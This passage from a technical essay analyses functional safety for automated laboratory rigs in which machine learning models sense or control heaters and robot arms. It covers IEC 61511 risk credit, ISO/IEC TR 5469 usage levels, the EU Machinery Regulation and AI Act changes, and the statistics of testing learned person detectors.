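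Neither kind of permission has a safety integrity rating. The specifications define what a server should do when a client lacks a token or a role, but they do not limit how often the server may fail to do it. The server usually runs on the instrument's ordinary computer, often in the same program that controls the heater, so a crash or a bad update can disable the permission check and the heater control together. Nobody can assign the check a PL or SIL without evidence of its failure rate and development process.

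Permissions also don't replace interlocks, because the server checks who is sending a command, not whether a hand is near the arm or the vessel is too hot. A client with the right token can still heat an empty vessel. A lock stops two clients from interfering with each other, but the client that holds it can still send a dangerous command.

In SiLA 2, losing a client does not necessarily put the equipment in a safe state. A client can set a timeout when it locks the server, and the server releases the lock if no valid request arrives in that time. Suppose a model takes the lock with a 60-second timeout, sets the heater to full power and then crashes. After a minute another client can take control, but the lock's expiry does not turn the heater off. If the builder wants the heater to turn off when the model stops sending requests, the controller needs a separate rule, and the cut-out has to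 work even if the controller fails to apply that rule.

LADS also has a function for lids and doors, with commands to open, close and lock them. A scheduler can use it to avoid sending the arm into a closed door. But the safety relay should take its signal from the door's own switch, because the reported state may be late or wrong. OPC UA has a separate part for safety communication, Part 15, which lets safety controllers detect corrupted, lost or delayed messages, but the locks and roles in LADS do not use it. Even with Part 15, the devices at both ends need their own SIL.

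### The process industry's rule for reactors

IEC 61511 has a more developed rule for reactors. The standard covers plants that make products such as chemicals, fuels and pharmaceuticals, so it may well not apply to a bench reactor. But the physics of overheating is the same, so a laboratory can borrow the rule.

IEC 61511 distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the process, from the safety instrumented system, which brings it to a safe state. Unless the plant qualifies the basic system to IEC 61511 as well, the two must be separate and independent enough that the basic system cannot compromise the safety system. This also limits which devices they can share. For example, they may not share a valve whose failure would both cause overheating and prevent the safety function from stopping it, unless an analysis confirms that the remaining risk is acceptable.

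The 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 limits the risk reduction a planner can claim for a protective action by the basic control system, such as an automatic shutdown at 95 °C, to a factor of ten. In effect, the planner must assume that the action fails at least once in every ten demands. A factor above ten would be in the SIL 1 range, so the planner would have to build the layer as a safety instrumented function.

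The planner may credit at most two of the basic system's protective actions, or only one if the basic system itself causes the demand. In that case, the action must be independent of the cause. A shutdown that runs in the same program as the faulty heater control therefore gets no credit, because the fault that overheats the reactor could also disable the shutdown.

This gives an upper limit for the value of a command gate that was not built as a safety function. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous heater command once a year, and the gate runs on a separate computer with its own temperature probe. With the maximum credit, one such command gets past the gate every ten years. The rig's cut-out has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, so it fails to stop overheating from this cause once in 2,000 years.

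The gate does not protect against a heater relay that welds shut. If that happens once in ten years, it also leads to an unprotected overheating once in 2,000 years. Together the two causes give:

1 × 0.1 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.001 per year

That is one overheating in 1,000 years, compared with about one in 180 years without the gate. Even with the full tenfold credit, the gate reduces the total risk by a factor of only 5.5, because one of the two causes bypasses it. A better cut-out would reduce the risk from both.

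### Who answers for an assembled laboratory

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Both exclude machinery specially designed and built for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories. A machine must meet all of these conditions, so the exclusion is much narrower than the general exemption for laboratories that people sometimes take it to be.

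The European Commission's guide to the Directive interprets the exclusion as covering equipment that is used for a particular research project and taken out of use when the project ends, but not general-purpose laboratory equipment, permanent installations or machines for routine testing. The Regulation keeps almost the same words, so this interpretation will probably apply to it too.

A robot arm from a catalogue is therefore not exempt just because a university buys it. The complete rig might be exempt if a research group built it for one study and will dismantle it afterwards. An automated laboratory that runs one project after another for years would have a weak claim to the exclusion, even if every project is research.

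Without the exclusion, the assembled laboratory may count as a machine in its own right. EU law treats machines as a single assembly if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole for a common purpose. According to the Commission's guide, the units must have a common function, affect each other's operation and share a control system. A cell in which one scheduler or learning model directs the arm, pump and reactor would probably qualify, but a room of instruments that people use separately would not.

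Anyone who builds such an assembly takes on the manufacturer's duties, even if it is only for their own use. They must assess the risks of the whole assembly, meet the safety requirements, keep technical documentation and apply the CE mark. The CE marks on the individual instruments do not cover the connections between them. Many instrument manuals also state that the assembler is responsible for the safety of any system that includes the instrument.

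If the exclusion applies, nobody has to fulfil the manufacturer's duties for the rig as a whole, and responsibility falls mainly on the employer. EU directives on work equipment and chemical agents require employers to assess the risks and protect their workers, whether or not the equipment has a CE mark. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard requires employers to have a written plan for protecting workers from hazardous chemicals.

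These duties apply to employers of both exempt and non-exempt laboratories, but only the exempt laboratory lacks a manufacturer's file on the complete system. The employer should therefore name one person to approve the assembly and keep its records. That person needs to know what each instrument can do alone, which liquids can come into contact, what stops when a cut-out trips, and which clients can write to which set-points. A safety officer cannot work this out from the instrument manuals alone, because the laboratory itself designed the connections and the model's permissions.

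## Deciding which role the model holds and what rules follow

A model's role depends on where its output goes, so inspecting the trained model does not reveal it. The same network can fill in a log, set a heater or decide whether an arm stops. The most detailed published scheme for sorting these uses is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The scheme has two axes. The usage level describes how the model's use affects a safety function, and the technology class describes how far engineers can show that the model has the properties a safety function needs.

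### Usage levels

Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-related system. At A1, the system can use the AI to make decisions automatically, as when a classifier's output triggers a stop. A2 is for AI that the system cannot use this way, usually because the AI only does diagnosis. A model that monitors the heater's contactor and warns a technician about worn contacts would be at A2. TR 5469 adds that this assessment can change depending on how important the diagnosis is. If the builder tests the contactor less often because the model monitors it, safety depends more on the model.

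Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only while developing the safety-related system. B1 applies if the function they develop can make decisions automatically, and B2 applies if it cannot.

At level C, the AI is outside every safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing that function's demand rate. This level also includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. At level D, the AI has no effect on a safety function because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". TR 5469's example is a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer separate.

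### Technology classes

Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Existing standards cover class II only in part, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods to fill the gap. For class III, existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify requirements and methods to fill the gap.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers can treat a machine learning model as class I once they have analysed and verified its fitted parameters. Suppose the rig estimates the temperature of the vessel's contents by adding 12u to the wall temperature, where u is the share of heater power and the 12 comes from fitting past data. An engineer can see that the correction never exceeds 12 °C and can compare it with the physics of the vessel. Engineers cannot do the same for a neural network that estimates the temperature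 from camera images. The network's software libraries may still be class I, but the trained model that runs on them is more likely class II or III.

Class II requires the most extra work. TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, finds methods to achieve them and sets criteria for accepting the result. For a system that detects hands near the arm, one desirable property of the data stage could be that the images include every type of glove in the laboratory. The developer must then argue that meeting all the criteria makes the remaining risk acceptable.

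### What the table permits

The following table gives the logic of TR 5469's own table in shortened form.

| Usage level | Learning during operation | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | No | Existing safety methods | Existing methods plus suitable extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| B1, B2 | No | Existing safety methods | Existing methods plus suitable extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
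| C | No | Existing safety methods | Existing methods plus suitable extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Possible | Existing safety methods | Existing safety methods | Existing safety methods |

Only a level D model may keep learning while the equipment runs, because tests cover a model's behaviour at the time of testing and further learning gradually changes that behaviour. A builder who wants to improve a level C model can still collect data from the rig, retrain a copy elsewhere and test it before installing it.

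TR 5469 recommends in its text considering adaptive systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, but a footnote to its table allows only static learning at those levels. The stricter footnote is the better rule for a bench reactor, because nobody is likely to repeat the safety tests each time the model updates itself.

The row for level C is also stricter than many builders expect. A class III model at level C has no accepted route, even though it performs no safety function. This affects most large neural networks that control equipment, unless the developer can make a case that the model is class II or the builder can separate it well enough for level D.

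### A decision procedure

The steps below are an interpretation based on TR 5469's definitions.

1. List the hazardous events and the safety function that deals with each. If an event has no safety function, decide whether it needs one before classifying the model.
2. Follow each output of the model to the place where it has an effect. Include displays that people act on.
3. If a safety function uses the output, assign A1 if the output helps to decide whether the function acts, or A2 if it only serves diagnosis.
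4. If the model only helped engineers to develop the safety system, assign B1 or B2.
5. If the model is outside the safety system but a wrong output could disable a safety function or change how often it has to act, assign C.
6. Assign D only with evidence that no such effect exists.
7. Determine the technology class, then check what the table permits.

Step 1 matters because the levels describe a model's relation to safety functions. If the laboratory has no safety function against chlorine, a model that controls the dispenser that can mix acid and bleach has no such function to affect. A careless reader might therefore assign the model level D, even though it could fill the enclosure with poisonous gas.

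A model can also have different levels for different hazards. The builder should apply the strictest level to the whole model, because the same software produces all its outputs.

### Five placements on the rig

| Placement | Role | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature estimator for the ordinary controller | Sensing | C | If the estimate is too low, the controller overheats the contents and the cut-out has to act |
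| Person detector that can stop the arm | Sensing | A1, or C if it is only an extra | The level depends on whether the required risk reduction relies on the detector |
| Set-point proposer behind a command gate | Proposing | Usually C | Harmful set-points that pass the gate place demands on the cut-out |
| Direct heater controller | Actuation authority | C | The cut-out has to deal with its errors |
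| Offline design aid that writes the cut-out's program | None during operation | B1 | The resulting program cuts the heater automatically |

If the arm's door interlock already meets the required Performance Level, a camera that also stops the arm when it detects a hand is an extra, and the builder can place it at C. If the builder later removes the door so that people can work next to the arm, the camera moves to A1 because it is now the only thing that stops the arm before it hits someone, even though the camera and its software are the same.

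The direct heater controller is at level C only while an independent cut-out protects the reactor. If the builder leaves out the cut-out because the model has never exceeded 90 °C, the model has to prevent decomposition and belongs at A1. The estimator and the direct controller share a level even though only the controller can switch on the heater. A builder therefore needs to know both the model's role, which shows what it can move, and its level, which shows how closely safety depends on it.

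The design aid would have a different level if it planned recipes for the reactor. The B levels would not apply, because it would not be helping to develop the safety system. It would be at level C if a bad recipe could overheat the contents.

One argument for placing the set-point proposer at D is that the model's error rate would hardly matter if the gate were itself a safety function. Suppose such a gate had 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.004 a year. Even if the model proposed a dangerous temperature every day, it could cause overheating only after the gate failed, which would happen about once in 230 years. With an ordinary gate that stops nine out of ten bad commands, about 36 of the model's dangerous commands would get through each year.

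The argument works only for commands the gate can recognise as dangerous. The gate can refuse a set-point of 130 °C, but a permitted 85 °C may be too hot for a batch that the gate has no information about. C is therefore the safer default for a proposer.

### One signal wired to three places

Suppose a neural network estimates the reactor's temperature from camera images and reads 30 °C low whenever a batch foams. At first, its output goes only to a log, over a one-way link. The wrong values affect nothing, so the estimator is at level D and may keep learning.

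The log must not influence people who control the reactor, though. If an operator reads 60 °C on a screen when the contents are at 90 °C and then raises the set-point, the estimator has affected the heater through the operator. TR 5469 warns that human supervision can add risk. Its example is a driver who is unaware of black ice on the road and takes over from an automated vehicle because it is driving slowly.

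Suppose the ordinary probe keeps getting dirty, and a technician connects the estimator to the controller in its place. When a batch foams, the controller heats the contents towards 110 °C to bring the estimator's reading up to 80 °C. The cut-out, which has its own probe, trips at 105 °C. Connecting the estimator to the controller has moved it to level C, so it must no longer learn during operation.

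Twelve foaming batches a year place twelve demands on the cut-out. That exceeds the low demand mode limit of one a year, so the cut-out's probability of failure on demand, 0.005, is no longer the right measure. The builder has to reassess the cut-out by its dangerous failures per hour, even though the device itself is unchanged.

If the technician instead connects the estimator to the cut-out, the estimator moves to A1. With foam in the vessel, the cut-out receives a reading of 105 °C only when the contents are at 135 °C, 15 °C above their decomposition temperature. A stuck relay would then cause the accident the cut-out was meant to prevent. The builder should therefore record the approved destination of each model output and use connectors that do not fit the safety circuit.

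### Whether a learned component may perform a safety function

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. A favourable classification in TR 5469's table does not override such a ban. If the applicable standard does not forbid AI, the table leaves a route for using a learned component in a safety function, provided the component is in class I or II and no longer learns. There is no known route for class III. For most laboratory rigs, a thermostat or a door switch provides the same protection with much less work. A learned component makes more sense for tasks that no simple sensor can do, such as telling a gloved hand from a bottle.

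TR 5469 is guidance, and its table is labelled as an example. Nemko, a testing company, notes that compliance with TR 5469 is voluntary and cannot be certified on its own. A supplier can use it to explain why a person detector is safe, but a buyer should ask which standard the detector was certified to.

ISO/IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. ISO/IEC say Part 1 will contain requirements to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, written by a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 will contain examples of application, and BSI say its scope is unchanged from the original document.

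Part 3 was a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. This is an early stage, and the committee must address the comments before it can publish. ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024, but their current stage is less clear. Builders should check the ISO catalogue before they quote either part in a contract, and should not treat a draft as a requirement.

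### The Machinery Regulation

Some legal duties in the European Union do not depend on these documents. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries give the uncorrected date, 14 January.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), Annex I, Part A of the Regulation lists six categories of product for which a third party must assess conformity. Two concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, if those systems have not been sold separately. Under point 6, the assessor examines only those systems, so a learned hand detector would not bring the rig's pump into the assessment.

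The Regulation provides for this assessment, which implies that a learned component can lawfully perform a safety function. Its criteria for adding further categories to Part A include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty in risk assessment methods, and both are present for learned safety components.

Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.2.1 applies to control systems in general, so it also matters for models at level C. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not cause a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe, and data must be recorded.

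Like ISO/TR 22100-5, the Regulation does not specify which component must enforce the boundary, so a builder should choose one without learned parts. The arm's boundary also needs a margin. If the arm can travel half a metre past the boundary before its drive removes power, the boundary has to be at least half a metre from anywhere the arm could hit someone.

For the heater, the builder could limit the model to 46% of full power. The contents would then settle at 89 °C at most (20 + 0.46 × 150 = 89), and the limit would work without a temperature sensor. Warming would be slower, as with a smaller heater, taking about 34 minutes from 20 to 80 °C. A smaller heater would also protect against a stuck relay, but this limit would not, so the rig would still need its cut-out.

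Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This ban explicitly covers the machine's learning phase.

Suppose a model learns that trips at 105 °C ruin batches and raises the trip temperature to 118 °C. With the heater stuck at full power, the contents take about 260 seconds to go from 105 to 120 °C, but only about 40 seconds to go from 118 to 120 °C. A probe reading 3 °C low would use up that 2 °C margin. The simplest way to prevent this is to use a cut-out that has no network address the model could write to and whose trip temperature can only be changed with a physical tool.

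A model can also make a limit inadequate without changing it. If the model learns to move the arm at 1 metre per second instead of 0.25, the arm travels four times as far during the interlock's response time. So the builder should also treat the arm's maximum speed as a protected setting.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning after installation, but it is less clear whether it covers the more common case of a model that learned during development and has not changed since.

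Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the Regulation more widely, as covering behaviour that comes from learning, whenever the learning took place. On this reading, a frozen neural network that performs a safety function needs third-party assessment. Intertek sells such services and gains from this reading, but its argument has some merit because a frozen network can fail on an unfamiliar image just as a changing one can.

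The wording of Annex III gives some support to the narrower view. It requires the risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model does not evolve further.

On the narrow reading, however, points 5 and 6 would mainly cover components that keep learning while they protect people. TR 5469 does not allow such components in safety functions. The law would then require the strictest assessment for products that hardly any careful manufacturer would build, while most learned safety components would not need it. The wide reading is therefore more plausible given the law's purpose, though a court might still prefer the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving".

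In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* of September 2025, several industry associations cited the risk of differing interpretations. They wanted third-party assessment under points 5 and 6 to start at least 24 months after the European Commission settled the topic in its guide to the Regulation. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any postponement. When the EU amended the Regulation in July 2026, it kept both points and the date of 20 January 2027.

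A manufacturer of a learned safety component should plan for third-party assessment unless the Commission adopts the narrow reading. Even that reading may reduce the assessment work less than it seems to, because Part B of Annex I separately lists protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, whether or not they contain machine learning. A hand detector with a frozen model would fall under Part B, which has its own assessment procedures.

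### The move out of the AI Act's direct duties

A second set of rules, in the EU's AI Act of 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product requires third-party assessment. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI systems covered by the laws in Section A of the annex. Most of these duties do not apply directly under Section B, where the product law has to include equivalent requirements.

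The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It deleted the old Machinery Directive from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B. It also requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and incident reporting.

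The main argument for the change is that it would avoid duplication. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which both laws could cover. Cooley, a law firm, likewise describes the change as a solution to dual compliance. A machine builder would have one law to follow and could assess the model together with the guards and interlocks around it. This suits the rig, where the danger from a heater controller depends heavily on the cut-out.

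ETUC objected to the change in an article for Social Europe, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. A recital in the Omnibus supports this point by listing three articles that let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The legislators evidently considered these insufficient for machinery, but they kept other products, such as medical devices, in Section A.

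ETUC also described the period until August 2028 as a two-year limbo, which is only partly right. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for all Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any earlier if it had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's limits on self-evolving control systems apply from January 2027, although they are much narrower than the AI Act's duties.

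The greater risk comes after August 2028. If the Commission is late, or if the Parliament or the Council objects to its delegated act, the AI Act's duties will still apply to medical devices from that date, but machinery will have no equivalent. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. ETUC replied that standards cannot create a protection that the law lacks. That is correct, because a manufacturer can ignore a standard that no legal requirement backs.

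In its article, ETUC also warned against narrowing the term "safety component". Its example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The brake still counts as a safety component under the amended AI Act because its purpose is to prevent injury. The Act now excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation, but it still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

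The dispute over "self-evolving" is a bigger problem for the forklift example. An AI system is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen braking model does not count as self-evolving, it may not meet that condition, so the Commission's new requirements might not apply to it.

The rig's direct heater controller is also hard to classify. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it. The reactor can't work without a heater controller, so the controller is not a safety component under that regulation. It might be one under the AI Act's wider definition, because its failure could overheat the contents. The manufacturer could argue that the cut-out prevents this danger, but would then need evidence that the cut-out is independent of the model.

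## When the model senses

A learned measurement can feed the ordinary controller or a protective cut-out. As the foaming batches showed, when the controller uses an estimate that is too low, the cut-out has to trip, but the same error in the cut-out's input disables the protection.

An estimate used for control needs to be close most of the time, but one used to trigger a stop must also be close in the worst cases. A low average error doesn't rule out a large error in a single batch. An estimator that is off by 0.2 °C in 99 batches and reads 30 °C low in the one batch that foams has an average error of only 0.5 °C.

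### The one-way rule

A builder can limit the harm from a poor learned detector by letting it trigger a stop but not release one or override a conventional sensor. This is a design principle, not a clause from a standard.

Suppose a laser scanner next to the arm misses one approach in 10,000, and a learned camera detector misses one in 100. If either device can stop the arm, a person goes undetected only when both fail, so the combined miss rate is at most the scanner's one in 10,000. If the arm stops only when both devices detect someone, a miss by either leaves it running, and the combined miss rate is about one in 100. The first arrangement is safe even if the detector's true miss rate is unknown, provided that adding the detector does not disturb the scanner's wiring or slow its response.

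The builder has to define "stop" separately for each hazard. A learned temperature estimate may switch the rig's heater off but not on. But in a reactor that needs constant cooling, a detector that could halt the cooling pump would add a hazard.

The rule reduces the arm's working time. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that gives a false alarm in one image in 10,000 stops the arm 3.6 times an hour. If each stop takes two minutes to clear, the arm is idle 12% of the time, and the operators have a good reason to disconnect the detector. Requiring two alarms in a row prevents stops from isolated false alarms but adds a tenth of a second of delay. The arm would still stop for a lab coat on a hook that looks like a person in every image.

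### Cameras that mute a forklift's own sensors

NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is a design that uses cameras in the building to protect people near robots. Learned software detects people and vehicles, another program combines the events from several cameras, and a "Safety Decision Maker" selects a command. In one of the two examples in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, a robot slows down when a person is within two metres and stops when a person is within one metre. This arrangement follows the one-way rule if the robot's own safety sensors stay active.

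The other example breaks it. Inside a trailer, an autonomous forklift's own sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. The decision maker mutes the forklift's on-board safety function when the cameras show that the forklift is in the trailer and that nobody is in the trailer or in a restricted area near its gate. It restores the function when a person appears or a fault occurs.

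The argument for muting is reasonable because a forklift that keeps stopping for walls is hardly usable. But while the on-board function is muted, people's safety depends on the cameras. The camera system is then at usage level A1 and must reach the required Performance Level without help from the sensors it has switched off.

The example also counts people crossing a virtual tripwire, adding one when someone enters the trailer and subtracting one when someone leaves. If a lapse of a fraction of a second makes the cameras miss one entry, the count stays at zero. The forklift can then keep running with its sensors muted, endangering that person for as long as they stay inside, which can be several minutes.

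NVIDIA says the decision maker runs on a Functional Safety Island, a group of processors isolated from the main AI computer. This protects the decision from a crash or interference on the main computer. However, if the camera software misses a person, the island cannot correct the error, because it only receives the events that the software reports. The *Integration Guide* also covers a version that runs on the main processor, so a buyer should check which version the supplier has installed.

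After a fault, NVIDIA's decision maker holds the safe state until it receives a release request. The sample program that receives its commands sends one automatically when it first makes contact. A builder who wants a person to perform every reset has to change this behavior.

### Unfamiliar inputs, confident errors and drift

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 photographs from the public COCO collection that contain people. The detector found 64.3% of the people. The researchers then added a learned monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a general vision model and rejects an image if the two differ too much. With the monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images.

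Three established methods for spotting unfamiliar images did much worse, raising the share to 65.5% at best, probably because the detector misses many people in ordinary photographs, which these methods don't flag as unfamiliar. A builder therefore can't assume that a detector works whenever its input looks familiar.

The detector still missed many people in unfamiliar images that the new monitor accepted. It found 71.4% of them in pictures with rain, snow or fog, and only 29.5% in sketches. COCO contains many small and partly hidden figures, so none of these percentages applies directly to a camera above a robot arm. Even so, the 84.5% detection rate leaves about one person in six undetected. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean around 1,800 false alarms an hour, far too many for the alarms to trigger a stop directly.

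A detector usually draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Lowering the score needed to trigger a stop helps when the detector found a person but scored the box low, but not when it missed the person entirely and produced no box to score. Zimmermann and colleagues call these complete misses "silent failures".

Many input monitors check whether the input looks normal, which is simpler than checking whether the detector missed anyone. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a program that first records each camera's normal picture, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. It then reports a camera as untrustworthy if the lens fogs up, something blocks the view or the video stream fails. It also treats every camera as untrustworthy at start-up until the camera has delivered a run of healthy images.

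These checks are useful, but a sharp, well-lit picture of a person in an unusual protective suit would pass them all. The recorded reference can also be wrong. If a technician repeats the learning step while the lens is dirty, the monitor will treat the degraded image as normal.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example because a replacement sensor has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right answer changes although the inputs look the same. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the machine later runs faster, a distance that used to be safe becomes too short, and this change can't be detected from the sensor data.

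A check for sudden changes can miss slow drift. If the temperature estimator's reading falls by 0.05 °C a day relative to the true value, it will be 15 °C low after 300 days, but the change from one day to the next will never look suspicious. A weekly comparison with a calibrated probe would detect the drift.

### Errors that repeat from image to image

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues built a detector to stop a robot arm when a person comes near but not when an automated vehicle does (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). On a deliberately difficult test set of 2,520 images, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. They set a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, taken from Performance Level b (PL b).

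They calculated that nine consecutive images would be enough. If the detector has a 0.2518 probability of missing a person in any one image and the misses are independent, the chance of missing that person in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that the calculation fails if there are systematic errors, and they found several. The detector struggled to detect people bending down to tie a shoe or hidden behind a box. At ten images a second, someone who takes ten seconds to tie a shoe appears in 100 images, and the detector may miss them in every one.

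*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the same assumption of independence when it derives a requirement for a sign detector that needs a minimum number of hits in a series of images. If the arm detector needed five hits out of nine, it would miss about 5% of people even if its errors were fully independent, compared with four in a million if one hit were enough. However, requiring only one hit also makes false alarms more frequent.

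Using more images cannot correct an error that repeats in every image. If one approach in 100 involves a pose the detector never recognises, the detector misses at least one approach in 100, whether it uses nine images or 900.

The comparison with PL b is also flawed because the 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one group of nine images, while the limit is a rate per hour. At ten images a second, there are 4,000 such groups in an hour. If a person were in view the whole time, the expected number of missed groups would be about 0.016 per hour, or about 1,600 times the limit. A calculation of the real rate would have to include how often people enter and how many misses lead to danger.

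Kurzidem and colleagues used three ceiling cameras and a conventional motion detector to address these weaknesses. The motion detector can pick up a crouching person whom the learned detector misses, but only if the person moves. It may also respond to the automated vehicles that the system is meant to ignore, which would bring back some of the needless stops.

### How the loop changes the model's inputs

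TR 5469 notes that its basic diagram of an AI system leaves out the feedback loops that arise when a system changes the situation it measures. Such a loop can push a model out of the range in which developers trained and tested it.

Suppose the temperature estimator was trained on successful batches between 70 and 85 °C. After someone replaces a lamp, it reads 6 °C low in that range. It has no training examples above 85 °C, where its reading rises by only 0.1 °C for each further degree in the vessel. When the contents are at 85 °C, the reading is 79 °C, so the controller keeps heating. The reading reaches the 80 °C target when the contents are at 95 °C, which is above the working limit. By acting on the low reading, the controller has increased the error from 6 °C to 15 °C.

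If the reading stopped rising, the controller would keep heating until the cut-out tripped. A command gate that used the same estimate would not detect the fault either.

A test on stored images from the successful batches would have revealed at most the 6 °C error, because none of those images was taken above 85 °C. To find the rest, the builder has to let the estimator control a simulated heater, or the real one with water in the vessel and the cut-out active.

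People also adapt to the arm's behaviour. Once it stops reliably for people who walk up to it, operators may lean in closer or work beside it in postures that rarely appear in the training images. The arm can also block the camera's view as it moves towards someone. Footage recorded around a fenced arm is therefore poor evidence of behaviour around the same arm without a fence.

### How many tests are enough

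If a detector misses a fraction p of approaches, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the miss rate is one in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 trials is just under 5%. A test with no misses in 3,000 trials therefore supports a miss rate below about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n trials with no misses is about 3/n.

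The trials have to be independent and resemble the approaches that occur in service. Three thousand images from one video cover only five minutes and perhaps one person, so they may count as one trial. On the rig, where the operator reaches in six times an hour, recording 3,000 separate approaches would take 500 hours.

That still falls far short of PL d, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At six approaches an hour, a miss rate of one in 1,000 gives 0.006 missed approaches per hour, which is 6,000 times the limit if every miss is dangerous. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence by testing alone, the builder would need about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years of continuous operation on one rig. A single failure would raise the required test time to about 4.7 million hours.

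A fleet of 342 identical rigs could collect the hours in one year. But if the builder retrained the model or changed a camera during the year, the earlier hours might no longer count. The builder would also learn little about a different room from rigs in similar rooms.

Instead of testing for 342 years, makers of conventional safety devices combine measured component failure rates with a known structure and a controlled design process, and a reviewer can check each step. Nobody has an equivalent way to calculate a neural network's systematic error rate from its parts.

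### Simulation, other sensors and plausibility checks

Simulation can easily produce millions of approaches by people, including ones that would be dangerous to stage. NVIDIA use simulated camera streams to test the outside-in system together with real hardware. Such tests are good for finding failures but provide only weak evidence that failures are rare. Suppose one real approach in 100 involves a person wearing a reflective apron that the simulation does not include, and the detector misses half of these people. The true miss rate is then at least one in 200, even if the detector passed every simulated approach.

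A different type of sensor can add more, because it may fail on different occasions. Suppose the detector misses one approach in 1,000 and a pressure mat on the floor misses one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both miss one approach in 10 million, which would be enough for the rig's PL d. But the mat misses a person standing on a stool beside it, and the detector might not recognise that person's posture. If the mat fails in 1% of the cases the detector misses, both miss one approach in 100,000. The builder therefore has to test the mat on the detector's known failures as well as on ordinary visitors.

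A second algorithm that uses the same camera, like a motion detector, is less independent because a blocked lens defeats both.

A plausibility check compares a reading with a known physical constraint on the equipment. On the rig, a program without learned parts can calculate the temperature that a steady heater power implies (20 °C plus 150 °C times the fraction of full power) and raise an alarm if the estimator's reading differs from it by, say, 5 °C or more. An operator could then notice a wrong reading without knowing the usual heater power.

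This check can raise a false alarm. If a draught increases the heat loss by a tenth, the heater needs 44% of full power to hold the contents at 80 °C, and the check calculates 86 °C from that power. The check also works only once the temperature has settled, which takes many minutes on this rig. It is useful against drift, but the cut-out still needs its own probe.

### Delay and separation distance

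A correct detection may come too late. ISO 13855 sets out how far a protective device must be from a hazard so that the machine stops before a person gets there. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

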